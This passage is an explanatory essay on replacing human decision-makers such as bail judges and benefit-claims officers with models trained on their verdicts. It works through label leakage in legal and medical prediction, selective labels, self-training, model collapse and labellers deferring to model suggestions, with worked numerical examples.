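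Replacing every judge with a model of that judge would therefore have improved most judges' decisions but lost what the best judges knew. The office has the same problem if one of its officers is unusually good at noticing on the telephone that a claimant has misunderstood a question. The file doesn't record what she notices in a form the model can use, so a model of her verdicts may look much like a model of any other officer's.

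Psychologists have long discussed an extreme version of this, which Paul Meehl called the "broken leg" cue. A formula based on a racehorse's past results will still rate the horse highly after it breaks a leg, though anyone at the track can see that it won't win. Armstrong suggests that an analyst should override or rebuild the model when something important has changed, but adds that no researcher had found the problem to be serious. The bail evidence points to a problem with overriding, because most judges who thought they saw a reason to do it were wrong.

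Closer public attention doesn't seem to make overrides better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive elections were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Overrides are also an imperfect measure of what judges would decide alone, because seeing a recommendation can shift a decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found this effect among bail judges.

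### Would the claims office know?

Goldberg, like Kleinberg and colleagues, could say that a model was better than a judge because each study had a criterion to measure both against. Goldberg's criterion was a set of diagnoses, which are also human verdicts, but the clinicians who made them had more information than 11 test scores, and the diagnoses didn't depend on the ratings of his 29 psychologists. Bail suits this kind of research unusually well because the law requires the judge to predict something that later events can confirm or refute. Whether a claimant is entitled to an allowance depends on facts and rules, and in most cases no later event settles it.

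Goldberg proposed his method for settings without a criterion, but he had to test it where one existed. He thought it reasonable to assume that the results would carry over. Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average gain of .08 in tasks with an objective criterion and .03 in tasks where the standard was someone's judgment. This gives some reason for caution about his assumption, though the second figure comes from only four tasks.

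Where a criterion exists, an institution can usually do better by training a model on outcomes than by copying its judges. A simple formula that Goldberg derived from actual diagnoses reached a validity of .44, higher than any psychologist or any model of one. In New York, the model trained on defendants' behaviour reduced detention by twice as much as the model trained to predict judges' decisions. Armstrong recommends outcome-based models for the same reason. Bootstrapping is most attractive where outcomes are missing, but its success is also hardest to check there.

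The office could still measure its officers' inconsistency. It could put some files back in the pile a few weeks later, with the names changed, and count how often an officer gives the same answer. In one study Armstrong cites, bank loan officers gave repeated cases the same answer 89% of the time. A low rate would show that the office has noise to remove, while a high one would suggest that a model has little to offer beyond speed and cost. The rate would not show whether the officers' usual verdict is correct.

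The office also can't easily tell why an officer refuses a claim that the model would grant. She may be tired, or she may have just learned that the claimant's employer doesn't exist. One way to find out is to have a second officer investigate the claim independently. If both refuse it, tiredness is an unlikely explanation, though they may have made the same mistake.

The New York judges also continued to hear every case and produce new verdicts. Kleinberg and colleagues used records from that period to calculate what would have happened if a model had chosen whom to jail. They offer the figures as a measure of how much better decisions could be, expect that such models would in practice advise judges, and say they are not proposing to let an algorithm decide.

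## Does success on past verdicts show that a model can judge new cases?

In the New York bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues gave the predicted judge only facts that were on record before the real judge decided. Old files often contain more, because people add to them while deciding the case and afterward. A verdict model trained on finished files can learn to rely on those additions. It will then score well on past verdicts but may do much worse on undecided cases.

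This is called label leakage, where the input contains information that reveals the verdict and would not be available when the model decides a real case. Some leaks date from after the verdict. For example, a claims office might put a copy of its leaflet on appeals in the file whenever it refuses a claim. A model can then learn that a file with a leaflet is a refusal without learning anything about disability. Other leaks date from before the verdict but exist only because a person was already judging the case. An officer who doubts a claimant's account may ask a doctor for a report, and the request is a sign that a refusal is more likely, whatever the doctor writes back. Removing everything dated after the verdict would therefore remove the leaflet but not the request.

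A leak doesn't have to look like evidence. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, a paper on medical prediction, gives the example of researchers who collect mostly positive cases from one source and mostly negative ones from another, then assign ID numbers to the patients from the first source before those from the second. A model trained on these records can learn that a low ID number means illness. Computer scientists call this shortcut learning, and it also affects reward models, which may score an answer highly because it is long.

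### Predicting a judgment from its own text

Researchers who train models to predict court rulings mostly work with published judgments, because courts rarely give them the claim forms and other papers that the parties filed beforehand. Medvedeva and Mcbride's 2023 survey of more than 150 papers, *Legal Judgment Prediction*, found that only about 7% really predicted court decisions.

Judges know the outcome when they write a judgment, and the text can reveal it. Some phrases state the result, such as "the claim succeeds", and others imply it, such as a remark that the claimant "failed to establish" something. Judges also choose which facts to include, and tend to include those that support the ruling. In 2021, a group led by Medvedeva found that models predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights did worse when trained on documents from before the judgment. But early documents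 can also lack facts that the judge later relied on, so missing information may explain part of the drop.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried to measure the leak inside the judgments themselves. They used 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One decision can settle several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. For each claim, the models being tested received a description of a few words and a short summary of the facts. Language models had extracted both from the judgment, and the prompt for the summaries was designed to exclude the outcome. The models being tested then predicted whether the claimant won, lost, or got some other result, such as an order to produce more evidence.

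A language model labelled the outcomes of the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert with access to the full judgments labelled the 1,128 test claims. The researchers scored the predictions by macro-F1, which they calculated as follows:

1. For each outcome, find the precision, P. For "win", this is the share of claims predicted as wins that really were wins.
2. Find the recall, R, which is the share of real wins that the model predicted as wins.
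3. Combine them as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.
4. Average the F1 scores of the three outcomes, giving each the same weight.

Macro-F1 gives each outcome equal weight, so a model can't score well by ignoring rare ones. Claimants lost about 49% of claims, so a model that always predicted a loss would be right about half the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 22 out of 100.

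The best model gave weights to 5,000 common three-word phrases and scored 62.3. Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law read the same descriptions and summaries and scored about 51. To find out how much of the model's score came from leakage, the researchers had a language model pick out the phrases that plausibly revealed the outcome. It picked 200 of the 5,000, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". The researchers then trained and tested the phrase-based model with and without these 200.

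| What the predictions were based on | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| All phrases in training, with the 200 giveaways masked in the test | 60.9 |
| The giveaways masked before training | 61.6 |
| Only the 200 giveaways | 56.1 |
| Legal experts reading the same summaries | about 51 |

A model that used 4% of the phrases, all of them suspect, beat two specialists who had read everything. So outscoring humans doesn't show that a model reasons better than they do about employment law. The models also tended to do better on the 289 test claims in which at least one of the human readers had noticed a leak. The one exception used only single words, so it couldn't pick up a phrase like "judgment for claimant".

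Yet the full model did almost as well without the 200 phrases. It lost 1.4 points when they were removed from the test and only 0.7 when it was trained without them, and with 1,128 test claims such small differences could be partly chance. Both results make sense if the other 4,800 phrases carry much of the same information. Watson and colleagues conclude that the retrained model relied on a genuine legal signal, but it may also have relied on leaks that the list missed.

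The list was rough. A law professor and a PhD candidate each checked 30 of the phrases and agreed with each other on 73%. The language model agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. The model treated one phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", as a sign of a win. But "unauthorised deduction from wages" is also the ordinary name of a type of claim, so a worker could write it on the claim form before any judge had seen the case.

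Masking phrases also can't restore what the judge left out. Suppose a tribunal finds a dismissal unfair because the employer never met the worker to discuss the complaints against her. The judgment will describe the missing meeting and may barely mention the fourteen mornings she came in late. A summary of that judgment will favor her even with every word about the outcome removed. The claim form and the employer's reply would have given both sides in full. The score of 61.6 therefore doesn't estimate how well the model would do on those documents, and nobody can measure that until the tribunal releases them.

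The leak is cruder in some tests built from court registries, the official databases where courts publish their decisions. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses decisions from five European countries and takes the correct answers from the registries' own data fields. One task was to identify which of two kinds of document a Dutch text was. A keyword search for the name of each kind near the top of the page got 96% right, against 50% for always giving the same answer. All nine language models scored about 99% or 100%. Masking the names revealed a large difference between the models. One fell from 100% to 52%, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost almost nothing.

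That task only involves identifying what a document is. In another task, which was closer to judging, the models had to predict the outcome of French cases from the facts section, with the ruling removed. Seven of them got between 30% and 41% right, while always choosing the most common outcome would have scored 32%. This is weak evidence against verdict models in general, because Ovcharov used general-purpose models without training them on French outcomes. Most of the cases also came from the Cour de cassation, which reviews points of law, so the facts may do less to determine the outcome there than in a trial court.

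Hospital diagnosis codes are similar records made after the event. In the United States, staff finalise the codes for a stay only after the patient has left or died. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict deaths in hospital from these codes alone. They measured accuracy by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their models reached 0.97 to 0.98, helped by codes such as "brain death". They also reviewed 92 published studies that used the same public database to predict events within a single stay. Of these, 37 had used codes from that stay, although the database's documentation contains an explicit warning against this.

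A large language model's training data may have included the published judgment, so the model may contain the verdict even when the case file doesn't. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) describes the same problem in programming contests. GPT-4 could solve most problems published before its training data ended in September 2021, but not later ones. Cleaning the case file doesn't fix this, so a developer has to test the model on cases that courts decided after its training data was collected.

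### Forecasts from pending lawsuits

Researchers can avoid finished judgments altogether. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 835,190 filings and court orders from 102,721 civil cases in 12 American states. At each filing, their model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

The researchers took three precautions. They left out the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. When the model compared a new case with similar ones, it could use only those that had ended before the new case began. They also trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%, so that it always predicted later cases from earlier ones.

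The model correctly predicted the outcomes of 61% of the filings in the test. Always guessing settlement, the most common outcome among them, would have been right for 45%. The model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90% in about one filing in twenty, and about 95% to 97% of those predictions were correct. The best predictor was how often plaintiffs had won the most similar earlier cases. Details about the facts, the judge and the law firms improved predictions in cases that were already fairly clear but added little in the hardest ones.

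This is much better evidence of real forecasting than a score on finished judgments. For a lawyer deciding whether to accept an offer, it is close to the right test. It is less useful to a court that wants to replace its judges. A settlement is an agreement between the parties, so much of what the model forecasts isn't a judge's verdict. The model's inputs also include judges' earlier rulings in the case, such as whether to dismiss part of the claim before trial. Lera and colleagues included these because a lawyer would know about them. A model that replaced the judge from the start would have no such rulings to learn from.

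### Signs that somebody is already judging

The office's requests for doctors' reports show how much damage such an input can do. Suppose officers ask for a report on 2,000 of the year's 10,000 claims, and refuse 1,400 of those and 800 of the other 8,000. A model that refuses every claim with a request and grants the rest will agree with the officers on 1,400 refusals and 7,200 grants, or 86% of claims. It will do equally well on later years, because those files contain requests too. Once the model takes over, nobody asks doctors for reports. The model finds no requests in the files, so it grants all 10,000 claims, which the office could have done without reading them. The officers would have granted 7,800, so agreement falls to 78%.

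*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction for hospital records. A doctor's decision to order an unusual test reflects the doctor's suspicion, while the test's result reflects the state of the patient's body. The paper cites research on white blood cell counts in which patients with abnormal results had better three-year survival, on average, than patients with normal results from tests taken at unusual times. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried, and that worry can predict survival better than the test result does.

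Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could predict death in hospital mainly from doctors' actions, using billing records from 42.9 million admissions. The records listed what staff did on the first day, such as tests and drugs, but contained no test results. With these records and basic facts about the patient and the admission, the model reached an AUROC of 0.89. The best published models, which used full medical records, had reached 0.95. The comparison is loose, because the published models used data from two hospitals and the billing records came from 973. Still, a model with full records could get most of its accuracy from what doctors had already decided to do, which Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe as looking over the clinician's shoulder.

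Sepsis alerts are the best-studied example. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis throughout a hospital stay and alerts staff when the score is high. The model predicts an illness, so it isn't strictly a verdict model, but its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often start when they suspect an infection.

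*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) checked the model's scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The researchers looked for the first sign that doctors were acting on a suspicion of sepsis: an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood of very sick patients. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such a sign came before the patient met the formal criteria for the illness. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy using only the scores it had given by certain points in the stay.

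| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all stays involved sepsis, so before doctors had acted, the model did no better than picking patients at random. Blood cultures made the largest difference of any single order. The model's AUROC was 0.53 when only scores from before a culture was ordered were used.

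Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, since any model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic facts and past visits, with no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before any sign of treatment, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The Epic model's use of doctors' orders might explain the difference of about 0.06.

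Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. An alert can help by prompting a busy team to act on a suspicion it already has. But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reported that the alerts had a median lead time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in 2023.

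Results were much better for the second version, which Epic released in 2022 and hospitals adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they left out scores from after the doctors' first relevant order. The failure was therefore specific to the old model, and developers can build one that warns of sepsis before doctors show any suspicion.

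Doctors in that study could see the new model's alerts, which may have influenced what they ordered and when. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by running the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff its scores. Under the definition of sepsis that the model was trained on, its AUROC was 0.89. The AUROC did not fall when the study used only scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when the study used only scores from before the first lactate order. Another measure, which depends on how many flagged patients have sepsis, rose at the same time, so the drop may partly reflect a change in which patients the comparison included.

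Even the new version relies on work that people have already done, since its inputs include laboratory results, drugs given and procedures done. Epic recommends disregarding its scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and somebody has to decide to take the blood. For this reason Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Their definition of sepsis also required a culture and repeated doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis no doctor noticed or treated would have counted as not having it. The model can still be useful to doctors who go on examining patients, but its accuracy was measured in hospitals where doctors and nurses were at work, so we can't tell from the figures how it would do without them.

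### Rebuilding the file

Ramadan and colleagues recommend that developers fix the moment of prediction in advance, then check whether staff knew each input by then. They advise using the time at which the computer stored an entry, because other dates can mislead. For example, hospitals mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but add this mark after the stay, when they assign the diagnosis codes.

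If the model is going to replace the officer, it should be tested on what the file contained before anyone opened it. The claims office would have to remove from its old test files everything that an officer wrote, requested or corrected, including the doctors' reports. That leaves the claimant's form and whatever the office already held about her. Officers' notes from last year's claim could stay for a first test, since the model would have them in January. But officers will no longer write such notes, so the office should also test the model without them.

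Running the model on both versions of the same files shows how much it depends on the officers. In the example with the doctors' reports, agreement would fall from 86% on the finished files to 78% on the rebuilt ones. The office should compare the second figure with the agreement it would get by granting everything. That is also 78%, so without the officers' work the model does no better than granting every case.

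The original entries may be impossible to recover if officers typed their corrections over them. The office can instead start saving a copy of each form on the day it arrives. For a few months, officers decide claims as usual from the full files, while the model makes predictions from the saved copies and nobody looks at its predictions. This resembles the silent trial at Mass General Brigham, except that the model gets nothing the officers have added.

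A poor result could have two causes. The model may have relied on the officers' additions instead of useful facts on the form, in which case retraining it on the saved copies should help. If the retrained model still does no better than granting everything, the form probably doesn't contain what the officers learn by telephone, and the office will still need somebody to make the calls.

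## What can the model learn from once it decides the cases?

Suppose the claims office retrains its model on the saved copies of the forms and gets the error rate down to 5%. In January the officers stop deciding claims. The office still has 30,000 old files with human verdicts, but it no longer gets fresh labels, meaning verdicts on new cases from people who haven't seen the model's answer. It can leave the model unchanged, retrain it on the model's own verdicts, or retrain it on the claims that come back through appeals.

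### Leaving the model alone

A frozen model's error rate stays at 5% as long as the claims and the rules stay the same.

Suppose parliament then raises the income limit for the allowance from £20,000 to £22,000, and 300 claimants a year fall between the two figures and meet every other condition. The model's errors rise from 500 a year to 800 until the staff correct it by hand. The staff will know about a new statute. But when local employers switch from monthly wages to irregular shifts, the income box on the form stops meaning what it used to, and the staff get no notice of the change, which an officer would have learned about on the telephone.

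### Training on the model's own verdicts

If the office treats the model's 10,000 verdicts a year as labels, it has plenty of new data. What the model learns from that data depends on how the office records the verdicts.

For each claim, the model computes a raw score z and turns it into p, the probability of a grant. Training compares p with a target t, which is 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. The usual loss is:

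loss = −t × log(p) − (1 − t) × log(1 − p)

The gradient is the slope of this loss, and it determines which way training moves z and how far. For this loss it is simply:

gradient = p − t

Training raises z when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. Take a claim with p = 0.8. If the office stores the probability as the target, the gradient is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the model doesn't change. If the office stores the decision, "grant", the target is 1 and the gradient is −0.2. Training then raises p, perhaps to 0.85, and keeps pushing it towards 1. When the office stores its decision on a claim with p = 0.3, the target is 0, and training pushes p towards 0.

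Neither claim crosses the 0.5 threshold. If the second claimant qualified for the allowance, the model still wrongly refuses her, but now with almost complete confidence. In practice, all claims share the model's parameters, so a training update on one claim can move a borderline claim across the threshold. But the update contains no information about what an officer would have decided.

The added confidence does harm if the office relies on it. Suppose the staff recheck any claim with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and 600 claims fell in this range last year. After some rounds of self-training, hardly any do, and the staff may conclude that the model has improved.

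Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured the effect in a small language model. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers. Its accuracy on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. The researchers had rescaled the model's confidence at the start to match its accuracy, but by the end its confidence was about five percentage points too high. Among the 20% of answers the model was most confident in, accuracy fell from 87% to 80%.

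Self-training doesn't have to do this. If a model with p = 0.8 records "grant" at random 80% of the time and "refuse" the other 20%, the pushes cancel on average: 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The loop that Sumit and colleagues studied upset this balance because it dropped unlikely answers and trained on each remaining answer twice. In the one run where they removed both features, the model's answers stayed as varied as before. An office that records "grant" for every claim above 0.5 drops all the unlikely answers, so it upsets the balance much more.

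In another single run, keeping only the verdicts the model was surest of produced more overconfidence than keeping a random half. The researchers could correct most of the excess without labels by rescaling the model's confidence so that its average uncertainty matched the starting level. This works if the model is still about as accurate as it was at the start. If a change in the rules has made it less accurate, the same rescaling would leave it overconfident.

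Some developers use self-training because cases change. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a malware detector that learns from its own confident predictions about new programs. This can help when new warning signs appear alongside old ones that still work, because the model can learn the new signs from programs it already classifies correctly. The paper also warns of "self-poisoning", in which a model reinforces its own wrong predictions. The office would have this problem after the income limit changed, because the model would confidently label all 300 newly eligible claimants "refuse".

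### What appeals reveal

Appeals do bring in human verdicts, but only on the cases people appeal. Suppose the model decides 10,000 claims in its first year and makes 500 errors, of which 250 are wrong refusals and 250 are wrong grants. Of the 250 people wrongly refused, 50 appeal and win. The other 200 give up, and nobody appeals against a wrong grant. The office counts 50 errors and reports an error rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 5%.

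The office can't work out the true rate from the appeals. It would also see 50 successful appeals if the model had made only 50 wrong refusals and all 50 people had appealed, or if it had made 1,000 and one person in twenty had appealed. The people who appeal are also unlikely to be typical, since a claimant with an adviser and a folder of payslips is more likely to appeal than one who can't read the letter.

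Retraining on these cases corrects the model in only one direction, since every reversal turns a refusal into a grant. Suppose that after retraining on the 50 reversals, the model grants 200 more claims the next year, 100 that it would have wrongly refused and 100 that it would have rightly refused. It now makes 150 wrong refusals and 350 wrong grants, which is still 500 errors. If a fifth of the people it wrongly refuses still appeal and win, the office sees 30 reversals and reports that the error rate has dropped from 0.5% to 0.3%, and it would report a rate of zero if the model granted every claim.

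Banks have the opposite problem, because they find out when a loan they granted goes bad but not when an applicant they refused would have repaid. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) lists spam filters and card fraud detection among the other systems with this one-sided feedback. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) gives the problem's older name, "apple tasting", and notes that errors still count against the learner even when it gets no feedback on them.

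### Missing outcomes and missing verdicts

The appeals and the loans both involve selective labels, where earlier decisions determine which cases get a label. Medical researchers have long known a version of this problem as verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients also get the definitive test.

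In the New York bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that human deciders may act on information that isn't in the record. A fixed model removes that difficulty because it decides from the file alone. But it gives identical files identical verdicts, so there are no lenient decisions to compare with strict ones.

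An institution's options for dealing with a missing label depend on why it is missing. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between labels that exist for everyone but stay hidden and labels that are created only when someone is accepted. For example, a patient either has a disease or doesn't, whether or not a doctor tests for it. But a refused loan applicant has no repayment record, and the bank can create one only by lending her money.

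A missing human verdict is easier to supply. The office can give an officer the file for any claim, whether the model granted or refused it, and ask for a decision. This takes the officer's time, but the office doesn't have to pay out an allowance to get the verdict. It should ask soon, while the claimant can still answer questions about her circumstances.

Doctors sometimes use human judgment to fill in for a missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can make it impossible to observe whether a patient would have recovered. For those patients, the researchers rely on experts' guesses, which they call imperfect. In the claims office, an officer's verdict is exactly what the model was trained to predict, though the verdict may still be wrong.

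Outcomes aren't a perfect standard either. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision. A bank may be right to lend to a borrower with a steady income, even if she later loses her job.

### Nine thousand good borrowers

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example in which a model refuses 90% of applicants, all of them deserving, and retraining never reveals the mistake. Most of the paper is about populations that react to a model and whether repeated retraining stabilizes, but nobody in this example reacts to the model.

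In a bank version of the example, 9,000 tenants and 1,000 homeowners apply for loans, and all of them would repay. The model has a single adjustable weight, θ, which can't be negative. An applicant's score is θ × x, where x is −1 for tenants and 1 for homeowners. The bank lends to anyone whose score is at least zero, which means a predicted chance of repayment of at least 50%.

If θ is above zero, only the homeowners get loans, and they all repay. The bank retrains the model on the loans it made, and a larger θ fits them better, so θ goes up.

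| θ | Predicted chance that a tenant repays | Predicted chance that a homeowner repays | Average loss on homeowners | Average loss on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 2.75 |

As θ rises from 1 to 3, the loss on the bank's own loans falls from 0.31 to 0.05, while the loss over all applicants more than doubles. The model's predicted probability that a tenant will default gets close to 1, though the bank has never lent to a tenant. If every applicant had a label, the best θ would be zero and every applicant would get a loan.

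The example is deliberately extreme. A model with one weight can't represent the fact that both groups repay, and real groups are rarely so uniform. But more data of the same kind doesn't help real lenders either, just as the bank could retrain on a million homeowners and learn nothing more about tenants.

### A worst-case remedy

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the refused applicants in the training data and assuming the worst about them:

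1. For each refused applicant, set a lower and an upper limit on the chance that she would have repaid. If nothing is known, the limits are 0 and 1.
2. Work out the model's expected loss on her at each limit.
3. Use the larger of the two in training, in a slightly raised form that makes the mathematics smoother.
4. For accepted applicants, use the real label as usual.

A model that is nearly certain that tenants default is now penalized heavily, because they might all have repaid. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, retraining this way keeps the model's parameters within a bounded distance of those it would reach if the bank could see every label.

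Nearby parameters can still give different verdicts. With limits of 0 and 1 for the tenants, the method's formula leads to a θ of about 0.105, which is much closer to zero than 3 is. This puts a tenant's chance of repaying at 47%, but the bank requires 50%, so it still refuses all 9,000 tenants, and retraining again gives the same result. If the bank somehow knew that at least 80% of tenants would repay, the formula would give a θ of zero and everyone would get a loan.

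So the remedy depends on good limits, which the researchers get by assuming that similar people have similar chances. Suppose that applicants with a credit score of 600 repay 80% of the time, and that the chance of repayment changes by at most 10 percentage points for every 50 points of score. Someone with a score of 550 then has a chance between 70% and 90%. For someone with a score of 400, the range is 40% to 100%, which is too wide to be of much use.

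In a simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the limits for refused applicants narrowed to averages of about 16% and 24%. The model did nearly as well as one trained on every label, and came closer to it than a model trained only on accepted applicants did.

The researchers gave the method a figure for how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar people. A bank with a fixed cut-off can't learn this figure from its accepted applicants alone. In the simulation, setting it 50% too high or too low did little harm. In another experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random, which would require a bank to lend to some applicants below its cut-off. The claims office can get similar information more cheaply by sending randomly chosen claims to officers.

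### Keeping the old human verdicts

The office could also keep its old files and add the model's verdicts to them. Much of the evidence on this comes from research on "model collapse", in which generative models get worse as they train on the output of earlier models.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the idea widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a language model on text, had it generate a new data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Performance dropped when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they mixed a random 10% of it into each round. Rare material disappears first, because something that occurs once in 20,000 sentences will probably be missing from a sample of 10,000.

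A verdict model generates only the labels, since people still submit the claims. But it can still remove rare verdicts from the data. Suppose officers used to grant one in five claims from seasonal workers with missing payslips, for reasons not recorded on the form. The model gives each such claim a 0.2 probability of being granted and refuses them all. The new data then contains no grants for these claims, so a model trained on that data alone can't learn that officers used to grant some of them.

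Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. One of their results fits the claims office fairly well, because the inputs stay the same and only the labels come from the previous model, with some random noise added. Write E for the error of the first model, which learned from the original labels. After n rounds of training, the error is:

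- n × E if each round's labels replace the earlier ones
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E if the office keeps all the labels, including the originals

After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original if the office replaces its old labels with new ones, and about 1.55 times if it keeps them all. The second figure never goes above π²/6, or about 1.64, because each new round makes up a smaller share of the data, so its noise counts for less. Both errors are still higher than E, the error the office would have if it left its first model alone, so in this setting the new labels bring no benefit even when the old ones are kept.

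Adding data worked somewhat better in the experiments. Small language models trained on children's stories did as well or better in later rounds when the researchers kept the old stories, and worse when they replaced them. An image generator deteriorated slowly even when they kept the old pictures, and it seemed to stop drawing details such as glasses. Since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, the story experiment supports keeping the original data, whether people or models made it.

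Two of the same researchers helped write a broader criticism of the alarm about collapse, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). The team found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers. They argue that the worst predictions assume developers delete all their old data after each round, which nobody does with internet data. They still expect models to lose some rare cases but are unsure how many.

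Their reassurance is about large models trained on web text, and an office might well discard its old data, which they consider unrealistic. If it retrains every January on only the last three years of files, whether by choice or because it has to delete older ones for privacy reasons, no human verdicts will be left in the training data by the third January after the officers stop deciding cases.

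Two recent papers put further conditions on the benefit of keeping old data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), a review of the field, reports that mixing in synthetic data is safe only while its share of each round stays below a limit that depends on the task. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that adding to the data can fail to prevent collapse if developers' selection of the new data is biased. Their mathematical setting is very different from a claims office, but the result is a reason for caution about keeping only the verdicts that score highest on some measure.

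Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, examine groups of models that learn from one another. They find that a model's error stays under control if it gets information, directly or through other models, from a stable source such as real data. But a bad source can undo this benefit. In one of their examples, a model collapses when it learns from both a stable source and a model that trains only on itself. An office that bought labels from another office's model would therefore need to know where that model's labels came from.

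These results mostly measure error against a fixed target. After ten years of adding 10,000 model verdicts a year, the office would have 130,000 files, of which 30,000 (23%) would contain an officer's verdict. Those verdicts would help keep the model close to what officers used to decide. But officers applied the old £20,000 income limit in all of them, so the model can't learn the new limit from them.

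## What happens when the people supplying the labels have seen the model's answer?

The officers know the new income limit. Suppose the office brings them back to check every claim and retrains the model each January on their verdicts. To save time, the office shows them the model's answer above each file, and they confirm it or change it. The office gets 10,000 human labels a year again, but an officer who has just read "refuse" may refuse a claim she would otherwise have granted.

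*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 online workers labelled material that called for subjective judgment. Suggestions from a language model made the workers more confident but no faster. The workers adopted many of the suggestions, so their labels moved towards the model's. The same model therefore scored higher against these labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. On some categories its F1, which runs from 0 to 1, was as much as 0.56 higher.

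### A small model of deference

Take 1,000 claims a year of one kind. Officers working alone under the new rule would grant 70% of them, and we can call this rate h. The model still gives each of these claims a 60% chance of being granted, and we can call this f. Write a for the officers' deference to that answer, on a scale from 0 to 1:

Share granted after seeing the answer = (1 − a) × h + a × f

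Officers with a = 0 ignore the model, and officers with a = 1 copy it. If a = 0.9, they grant 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 60%, or 61%. The office retrains on these verdicts, and the new f is 61%. Subtracting h from both sides gives the general rule:

new f − h = a × (old f − h)

Each retraining therefore multiplies the model's error by a.

| Deference (a) | Error after one retraining | Error after ten retrainings | Disagreement the office can measure at the start |
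|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0 points | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 0.01 points | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 9 points | 3.5 points | 1 point |
| 0.99 | 9.9 points | 9.0 points | 0.1 points |
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points | 0 points |

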